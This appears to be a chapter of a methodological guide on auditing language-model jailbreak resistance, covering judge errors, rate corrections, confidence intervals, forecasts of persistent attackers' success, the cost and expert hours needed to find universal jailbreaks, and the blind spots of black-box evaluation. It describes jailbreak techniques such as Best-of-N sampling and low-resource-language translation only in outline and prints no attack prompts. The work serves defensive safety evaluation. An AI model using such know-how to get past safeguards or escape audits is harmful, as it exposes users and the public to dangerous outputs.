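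A judge can also miss more successful jailbreaks in one subject than in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology report for FAR.AI's leaderboard, describes a judge that agreed with people on 89% of 600 replies. It rarely flagged a harmless reply, but it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the true attack success rate in both subjects were 50% and the judge made no false alarms, the measured rates would be 33.5% in biology and 44.3% in cybersecurity, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the biology safeguards were better.

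An overall agreement rate can hide which mistake a judge tends to make. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, Llama Guard agreed with people more often than a GPT judge did but flagged more of the harmless replies as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the false-positive rate separately because false positives inflate the attack success rate.

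### Counting words instead of harm

Keyword scoring is the crudest common judge. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains phrases like "I cannot", and often counts everything else as a successful attack. This can greatly inflate the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues combined results from three models for an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to keyword scoring, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to the language-model judge. It ranked first of eight attacks by keywords and last by the language model. They read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which is useless to an attacker but contains no refusal.

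No one had checked the language-model judge against human labels on these replies, so its 2.7% may not be correct. The language model also wasn't always the strictest judge. For the nested-story attack, it found successes on 37.3% of requests, while the trained classifier found none.

Counting refusals by keyword can also make a system look more cautious than it is. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined their earlier tests of models that can read images. Some of these tests added instructions to consider whether a request was safe before answering. The models often repeated words such as "harmful" or "unethical" and then answered normally, but the keyword rule counted those replies as refusals. Out of 28,000 replies to harmless questions, it flagged 7,532, while an audit with a language-model judge estimated that only about 138 were refusals.

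The error varied between defences. About 90% of the answers that the rule mistook for refusals came from tests with one kind of instruction, which asked the model to reason step by step about safety. A comparison between defended and undefended models would therefore confuse changes in wording with changes in behaviour. The figure of 138 is uncertain, because the judge was inconsistent about which rare replies were refusals, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the keyword count to be right.

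### False alarms add up

More attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies to the same request. Under the one-success-in-$K$ rule, one such mistake is enough for the request to count as jailbroken.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this happens in practice. Its researchers collected replies to several attacks, including Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and kept those that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before a correction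 for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

Four other judges did little better than chance on replies from this collection, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. That probably overstates the problem for an ordinary audit, because every reply in the collection had already been counted as a success by one judge, rightly or wrongly, which removed the clear refusals that judges handle easily. But the attacks that make the most attempts are likely to produce many of these hard cases. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

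The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. In a small audit, a person can read them all. Checking 20 apparent failures takes an hour or two and removes most of the false alarms, although it won't find the harmful replies that the judge missed.

### Correcting the rate

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can solve the earlier equation for $\alpha$. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, the corrected estimate is

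$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\hat p-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. If an audit observes a rate of 12% with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{0.12-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 0.082$$

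so about 8.2% of the replies were really harmful.

The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the error rates are also estimates. If the FPR of 0.05 came from five mistakes on 100 harmless replies, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Across that interval, the corrected rate falls from about 11% to about 1%. Sending more test prompts wouldn't narrow this range much, so the auditor would need more human labels.

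The formula fails altogether when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. The MLCommons benchmark is a real example. As mentioned earlier, its judge flagged 37.9% of the harmless replies and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones, which gives a TPR of 0.836. The observed rates were 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for transformed ones, so the corrected rates would be

$$\frac{0.1108-0.379}{0.836-0.379}\approx-0.59,\qquad \frac{0.1865-0.379}{0.836-0.379}\approx-0.42$$

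A harmful-reply rate of minus 59% is impossible. With a false positive rate of 37.9%, the judge should have flagged about that share of the replies even if all of them were harmless. The error rates measured on the human-labelled replies evidently don't apply to the whole benchmark. One likely reason is that the labelled replies, which came from 15 seed prompts under attack, included fewer clear refusals.

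This affects the Resilience Gap as well. If the judge had the same error rates in both rounds, the false positives would cancel and the measured gap would be

$$\mathrm{RG}_{\text{measured}}=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\cdot\mathrm{RG}_{\text{true}}$$

A poor judge would then make the gap look smaller than it is. But Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may differ between rounds. If they do, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

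The denominator, $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, measures how well the judge separates harmful replies from harmless ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small, because dividing by it magnifies every error. Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and using them to correct another's results is also risky. Fiedler tested judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge's difference was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that used shared error rates on these questions ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. The same mathematics applies to judges that look for harm.

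So an auditor needs human labels for each system and, if possible, for each type of transformation. The report should show the raw rate next to the corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits set for them, reports both rates for a judge that flags too much. It treats the corrected rate as a check on the main result and limits it to between 0 and 1. Applying that limit to the MLCommons figures would turn both into zero and hide the evidence that the error rates don't fit.

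### How much could be chance?

A perfect judge would still leave the luck of which prompts the auditor happened to pick. Suppose an audit sends 264 independent prompts and finds no harmful replies. The true rate isn't necessarily zero. If it were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{264}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/264}\approx 0.011$$

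The audit shows, at 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is below about 1.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this bound.

When there are some failures, the usual textbook interval works badly for rates near 0 or 1. With no failures, it has no width at all, as if the auditor were certain. Pratap and colleagues use the Wilson interval for this reason:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

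where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. The four models in their study that resisted all 100 single-message attacks could, by this formula, have true rates of up to 3.7%. Larger rates are also less precise than people tend to assume. The 50% that Nguyen and colleagues found for repeated plain prompts came from 25 successes on 50 requests, and the Wilson interval runs from 37% to 63%.

Two systems can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Suppose system A fails on 30 of 264 seed prompts and system B on 15 of the same 264. The intervals, 8.1–15.8% and 3.5–9.2%, overlap. But if A also failed on every seed that B failed on, the systems differ on 15 seeds, and A is the one that failed on each. If the systems were equally vulnerable, all 15 would fall on the same system about once in 16,000 tests. An auditor who tests both systems on the same prompts should therefore compare the results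 prompt by prompt, not just the two totals.

### Many versions of one seed

The calculation for 264 prompts assumes that they are independent. An audit that reaches 264 by applying 11 transformations to 24 seed prompts provides much weaker evidence. If a model refuses a request for a dangerous recipe because it doesn't recognise the substance, it may refuse all 11 versions for the same reason, in which case the other ten replies add little information.

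A standard approximation from survey research shows how much this matters. With $m$ seeds, $K$ versions of each, and a correlation $\rho$ between results for the same seed, the replies are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table shows what no failures in 264 replies would establish if they came from 24 seeds with 11 versions each.

| Correlation within a seed | Equivalent independent replies | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
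|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 264 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 66 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 24 | 11.7% |

The auditor usually won't know the correlation in advance and can't estimate it from a test with no failures, so it is more cautious to count seeds than replies.

If the audit has found some failures, the auditor can calculate an interval with a *clustered bootstrap*. A program draws seeds at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the list contains. It keeps all the replies to each seed together and recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates gives the interval. ScopeBench resamples whole tasks this way. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, resamples whole cases to avoid treating related queries as independent. If the auditor has corrected the rate for judge error, Fiedler recommends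 resampling the human-labelled replies as well, so that the interval includes both sources of uncertainty.

None of these intervals covers bias in the choice of seeds, such as the screening of the MLCommons prompts.

### Comparing subjects and versions

Chouldechova and colleagues object to the common practice of reading a table of rates by subject as a list of a model's weak spots, because nobody has made the prompts equally difficult across subjects. A model might face the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate exam on hate speech, and the difference in rates would then reflect the difficulty of the prompts. The comparison makes more sense if the prompts for each subject are a fair sample of what users ask. It would then show where harmful replies are most common in use, but not that one safeguard is inherently weaker than another.

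Using the same test on two versions of a model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the developer may have trained the newer version on that test. Tests also sometimes have to differ to measure the same thing. For example, an audit of a chatbot for Canada needs separate English and French prompts, and perhaps separate judges, but it can use one definition of harm for both languages.

### What a report must state

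A reader needs the following information to interpret an attack success rate or compare it with another:

- **Purpose and prompts.** The threat model, the source of the seed prompts, and how the auditor selected them.
- **Target system.** The model version, system prompt, filters, and settings for the length and randomness of replies.
- **Counting rule.** Whether the percentage is of seeds or replies, how many attempts each seed received, when the attempts stopped, and whether anything chose among the replies before the judge saw them.
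- **Resources.** The number of separate searches, any other models that helped, and what access the attack needed. Two attacks with the same number of replies can differ greatly in cost.
- **Plain baseline.** The rate for unchanged prompts with one attempt, and with as many attempts as the attack received.
- **Variants.** Every variant tested, including the failures, with each one's rate and the mean, best and union rates.
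- **Judge.** The definition of harm, the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and whether the same model also guided the attacks. The report should give the true- and false-positive rates for each system and type of transformation, with the number of human labels behind them.
- **Uncertainty.** Raw counts, confidence intervals, and how the calculation handled several versions of the same seed.
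- **Harmless requests.** The system's performance on harmless tasks under the same transformations, and how often it refused them.

Some of these details may be too sensitive to publish, but the auditor should still keep every prompt, reply and label. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because other researchers' records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

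## What does a small audit say about a persistent or inventive attacker?

A small audit might send each seed prompt 10 or 100 times. An attacker with a simple program can send it thousands of times, and can also try attacks that the audit left out. A *persistent* attacker repeats the same kind of attempt, with some random variation, until one works. An *inventive* attacker searches for a better kind of attempt, often using the model's replies as a guide. Auditors can forecast the persistent attacker's success fairly well from a small sample. They can't do this for the inventive attacker, so they measure how much money or expert time it takes to find a bypass.

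### More of the same

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build on a discovery from 2024. That year John Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N, the random-change attack mentioned earlier, and found that its success rate rose along a regular curve:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)\approx a\,N^{-b}$$

An auditor could measure the start of the curve and extrapolate the rest. But the steepness, $b$, differed widely between attacks, models and judges, and it was unclear why.

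Calculating each seed's chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts directly from its observed success rate fails for seeds that resisted every attempt in the audit. A seed with a true success rate of 1 in 500 per attempt has an 82% chance of resisting 100 attempts. The calculation would then treat it as permanently safe, even though 1,000 attempts would break it 86% of the time.

Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, assumes that the seeds' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The auditor fits the curve to the number of successes for every seed, so a seed with no successes counts as evidence of a low chance, not a zero chance. If a seed's chance per attempt is $\theta$, it survives $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for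 large $N$,

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Dividing this by the same expression for the $n$ attempts in the audit removes the gamma functions:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If an audit finds an ASR@100 of 60% and an $\alpha$ of 0.3, the forecast is 80% at 1,000 attempts and 90% at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of seeds that still hold out. A smaller $\alpha$ means that more of the seeds are almost impossible to break, so the success rate rises more slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

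The same formula can be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs. In the example, reaching a 95% success rate would take about 102,000 attempts per seed. If $\alpha$ were 0.4, it would take about 18,000, so a modest error in $\alpha$ affects this estimate much more than it affects the forecast success rate.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the result of 1,000 attempts. The table gives the results with one judge, in percent.

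| Attack | Target | Actual ASR@1000 | Simple forecast | SABER |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random character changes | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6 | 77.2 | 89.4 |
| Random character changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 | 81.1 | 96.4 |
| Added text from a trained model | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2 | 63.4 | 74.3 |
| Added text from a trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewriting by a trained model | GPT-4.1 mini | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.7 |
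| Rewriting by a trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7 | 86.5 | 96.4 |

Over all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simple forecast. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its table of results do average 1.66.)

The number of attempts changed which attack was stronger, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random character changes succeeded less often than the added text on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 17 points higher. An auditor who tried each attack once would have misjudged which was more dangerous when used by a persistent attacker.

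The method works with a small audit. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In one case, Feng and colleagues used 10 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 50 attempts to within 0.25 points.

However, SABER's forecasts were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by up to six points, so an auditor should treat them as slightly optimistic. They also extrapolated by only a factor of ten, on two older models that complied with more than 70% of requests. A well-defended model may give no harmful replies in 100 attempts per seed, and then $\alpha$ cannot be estimated.

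The "actual" success rates are also based on a judge's verdicts. For random character changes on Llama, the rate after 1,000 attempts was 88.0% with the other judge instead of 97.6%. Each additional attempt is another chance for a harmless reply to be marked as harmful, so SABER can accurately predict the rate measured with a judge and still greatly overstate the number of harmful replies.

An auditor should give a range with the forecast. If the interval for $\alpha$ in the earlier example ran from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast for 10,000 attempts would run from 84% to 94%. Feng and colleagues' formula for this interval treats ASR@n as exact, which is unsafe in a small audit because, with 50 seeds, an observed 60% is compatible with a true rate of 46% to 72%. Resampling the seeds and repeating the whole calculation would account for uncertainty in both $\alpha$ and ASR@n.

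### The worst of many different prompts

SABER covers a fixed list of requests that an attacker tries repeatedly. A released model receives a stream of different prompts, and a developer may want to know how dangerous the worst of them will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from a much smaller test. It starts from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of success, and these chances form a pattern.

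Suppose the riskiest 1% of the prompts in a test each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

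To do this formally, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$

$$\log\frac{1}{n}\approx a\,Q(n)+b$$

Fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test gives $a$ and $b$. The line then gives $Q(n)$ for a larger $n$, which is converted back to a probability with $p=e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

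The main experiment covered requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

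The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it falsely reassures the developer. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

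Many weak prompts can also be dangerous together. If an attacker sends $n$ different prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

An attacker who sends 500,000 prompts, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of working, has an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data.

Most of these results needed more than black-box access. Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, which let them measure very small probabilities with little compute. In some tests they calculated only the probability of a key word given the start of the sentence. That probability matters only to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply, which many products don't allow.

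An auditor who sees only replies can estimate each prompt's elicitation probability by sending the prompt many times. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or a million replies in all. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when it would exceed 50%. This was easier than forecasting one-in-a-million events, because 100 replies are too few to measure a probability far below 1%. The test also counted any reply containing a certain keyword as harmful. The method requires ten prompts that sometimes succeed, and an auditor might not find that many for a well-defended model.

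Only the ten highest scores affect the forecast, so Jones and colleagues suggest that an auditor could do less sampling by dropping a prompt once its score is unlikely to be among those ten.

### When new attempts don't resemble the old ones

Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these do. Jones and colleagues left out attackers who adjust their prompts to the model. Developers may be able to use records from earlier products to test the kinds of prompts ordinary users send, but attackers have a reason to try kinds the developer hasn't tested.

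FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* allows a rough check of this assumption, although FAR.AI didn't design it for that. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) then built another 500 from the same blocks. FAR.AI called an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

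| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knew only the random results would have expected about 32 of the expert's 500 attacks to work on Grok and 9 on Gemini. The true numbers were 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini. The expert had only chosen the parts that tend to work and left out those that don't, without inventing a new technique or tuning the attacks to a particular model. So a forecast from random variation can badly underestimate a skilled person with the same tools. The expert's result also fills a gap left by Bugnot and colleagues, who found that stacking transformations mechanically seldom helps but didn't test combinations that a person had chosen.

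The random attacks did show where the models were weak. The random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of a subject with Grok or Gemini, so a small random audit may be a good guide to which subjects need more protection, even if it greatly understates how often a skilled attacker would succeed there.

The assumption can also fail because the developer changes the defences. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, tested nine transformations on three open models. They made each model begin its reply with each of its 100 most likely first tokens in turn, and sampled 100 continuations from each beginning. They then simulated a defence that steered the model away from beginnings that often led to harm. The strongest attack before the defence was applied wasn't always the strongest afterwards. A black-box auditor couldn't copy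 this method, because it needs token probabilities and control over the start of the reply. The defence was also a research tool that wasn't ready for use in a product. But the result is a reason to repeat the search for attacks after each change to the safeguards, rather than retest only the attack that was strongest before.

### The price of a bypass

FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding universal jailbreaks for each model. It divided the total spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gave $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of those found were close copies of each other, so FAR.AI separately estimated the cost of finding the first one in a given subject. This ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where the random search found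 none for either model.

The second estimate assumes an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The attacker then tests the survivors on more requests, up to a total of 103. That is about the number needed to distinguish an attack that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time. The expected cost is

$$\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r$$

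Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $K_1=8$, $K=103$, and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test. $|V|$ is the number of candidates that FAR.AI tried, and $w_v$ is the estimated chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction is the number of candidates an attacker would expect to try. The last factor, $r$, is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises as they become more alike.

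The dollar estimates depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the quick first test, they rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between about $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. FAR.AI varied the other settings too, and the order of the models never changed. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

FAR.AI's figures also cover only the price of the queries. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people to build. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next person may not have to search at all. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

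*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every subject. But in the technical paper, $58 is the average cost of an attack that worked in at least one subject. In that paper, neither the random nor the expert search found a universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5.

### What it means to find none

None of the 500 expert attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but 46% were universal jailbreaks for Gemini in at least one subject, and 77% were for Grok. This is good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common public techniques much better than Gemini and Grok do.

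Finding no universal jailbreak in a small audit is weaker evidence that none exists. By the rule of three described earlier, finding none among 1,000 random attacks means, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of all such attacks would pass the test. But the building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks, so about 300,000 could still pass.

Where its search found nothing, FAR.AI replaced $\sum_v w_v$, which would otherwise be zero, with 3 and reported a minimum cost of about $14,200. This minimum is the same for every such model and subject, and for attackers with and without the quick first test, although the formula suggests that it should vary with each model's prices and the number of tests per candidate. The $14,200 is best read as a rough indication of how far FAR.AI searched, not as a measurement of a particular model's strength.

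The judge missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology, so the audit may also have missed some universal jailbreaks there. If the judge's misses were random, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. These misses can't fully explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology, because the same procedure found ten for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. But they make the biology result less reassuring than the others.

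The most important limit is that FAR.AI fixed every attack in advance. It left out methods that adjust each prompt based on the model's previous reply, because running them on every request would have cost too much. The researchers say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

A different set of attacks can give a very different impression of the same model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, while the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because OpenAI's figure appears to describe the model's own refusals, whereas FAR.AI tested the complete service. A test set can also contain many attacks that each work on a few requests without containing one that works on 75% of them. Still, someone who had seen only FAR.AI's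 result of zero might have thought there was little left to improve.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort of inventive attackers more directly, by recording how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier system for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes, because an expert could apply a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

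The time an attack takes depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gave five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Reporting only the five hours would give a misleading picture of a company's safeguards as a whole. A more capable model also isn't necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

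An outsider with only the public product would probably need longer than AISI's experts, who may have had help from the developers. OpenAI has described giving AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off individual defences so that AISI could test the others separately. AISI didn't name the two systems in its comparison, so it is unclear how much help of this kind its experts had. AISI also expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert.

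Each of these times also probably comes from a single search, which makes it less precise than it looks. If search times vary like the wait for a random event with a constant chance per hour, a single search that took seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. Real searches don't follow this model exactly, because experts learn as they go, but the range is wide enough that an auditor should have several people search independently when the budget allows.

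### Fixed lists and adaptive search

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, so it suits comparing models and checking that an old weakness hasn't returned. But a developer can learn to block every attack on the list, and a score of zero is then weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. An *adaptive* search uses the target's replies to choose the next attempt. This is closer to what an inventive attacker does, but the result depends on the searcher's skill and budget, which makes models harder to compare.

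Automated adaptive search can defeat strong safeguards with black-box access. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI lists it among the methods left out of its leaderboard. A model can therefore resist every attack on a fixed list and still be vulnerable to a kind of attack that people already know how to carry out. The announcement came before FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it isn't evidence that those two models would fail.

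Developers can combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then running new automated searches against it. A small audit can do the same by splitting its budget between the fixed transformation set and a search that starts from whatever came closest to working.

The auditor also has to choose which model will search for attacks. Jones and colleagues tried using their forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack prompts and a more expensive one that could write fewer. Their choices were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast-based choices were right 79% of the time. The forecasts are therefore useful when the difference is large, but not much better than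 guessing when it is small.

Whatever the tool, the auditor should decide beforehand what counts as a bypass and when to stop, and should record the hours, queries and money used up to each success. The report should also state what the searchers already knew and what access they had. A search that finds nothing still gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find a bypass. On the same constant-chance assumption, 40 expert hours without a bypass would rule out, at 95% confidence, an average of less than about 13 hours for people with the same skills and access.

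## What can no affordable number of queries rule out?

Suppose only one in 10,000 of a self-driving car's test drives takes place in snow. The car could pass thousands of tests and still be unable to drive in snow. A customer in a snowy region would then encounter this failure on nearly every winter trip. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses a version of this example to introduce the general problem of failures that depend on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. For a chatbot, the condition might be a language, a long conversation or abusive wording that the auditor's prompts rarely contain.

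The forecasting methods described earlier don't solve this problem, because they work only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a trial release would only partly correct a mismatch between the two.

### How long it takes to meet a rare condition

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test queries that meet the condition. An auditor who draws $m$ queries at random misses the condition every time with probability

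$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\approx e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

To keep this probability down to $\eta$, the auditor needs about

$$m\approx\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. If one test query in 10,000 meets the condition, a 95% chance of meeting it at least once takes about 30,000 queries, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000. For a condition that occurs once in a million queries, a 95% chance takes three million.

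Meeting the condition once may not be enough. If the system fails in only a tenth of its replies under the condition, the auditor needs 300,000 queries instead of 30,000. The judge also has to detect the failure. Among 30,000 replies, the auditor can expect about three that meet the condition. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the auditor would have to find any real failures among about 300 false alarms.

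The same arithmetic limited software testing long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system, such as aircraft control software, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Even perfectly realistic tests would take that long, because these failures are also rare in use. The car's failure in snow, by contrast, is common in use and is hard to find only because the company chose the wrong tests.

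### A lower bound on the auditor's error

Srivastava also works out how wrong an auditor's estimate of the risk must be. The result uses two more quantities. $\delta$ is the share of real use that meets the condition, and $L$ is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't. For an auditor who draws $m$ test queries at random,

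$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The error is the average distance between the estimated risk and the true risk in use. The bound concerns two possible models, one safe and one unsafe, and holds for whichever one's risk the auditor estimates less accurately. It applies to every method of turning replies into an estimate.

Suppose the condition occurs in 30% of real use ($\delta=0.3$) but in only one test query in 100,000 ($\varepsilon=0.00001$), and the system always causes harm when the condition occurs and never otherwise ($L=1$). After 10,000 queries, the error is at least 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points. The table shows how slowly more queries reduce this minimum error at first.

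| Random queries | Chance of never meeting the condition | Lower bound on the error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 0.068 |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 0.028 |
| 300,000 | 5.0% | 0.004 |

In the proof, the auditor has one of two models and doesn't know which. Model A is safe, and model B behaves the same except under the condition, where it causes harm. In the example, the true risk is zero for A and 30% for B. With 10,000 random queries, there is a 90.5% chance that none meets the condition. In that case A and B give the same replies (or, if the replies are random, draw them from the same distribution), so the auditor has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of zero is right for A but 30 points too low for B, while an estimate of 15% is off by 15 points for both. No estimate has an average error over the two models below 15 points.

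Multiplying 15 points by the 90.5% chance gives a minimum error of 13.6 points, which is twice Srivastava's figure. The published proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks, so its bound is correct but lower than it could be.

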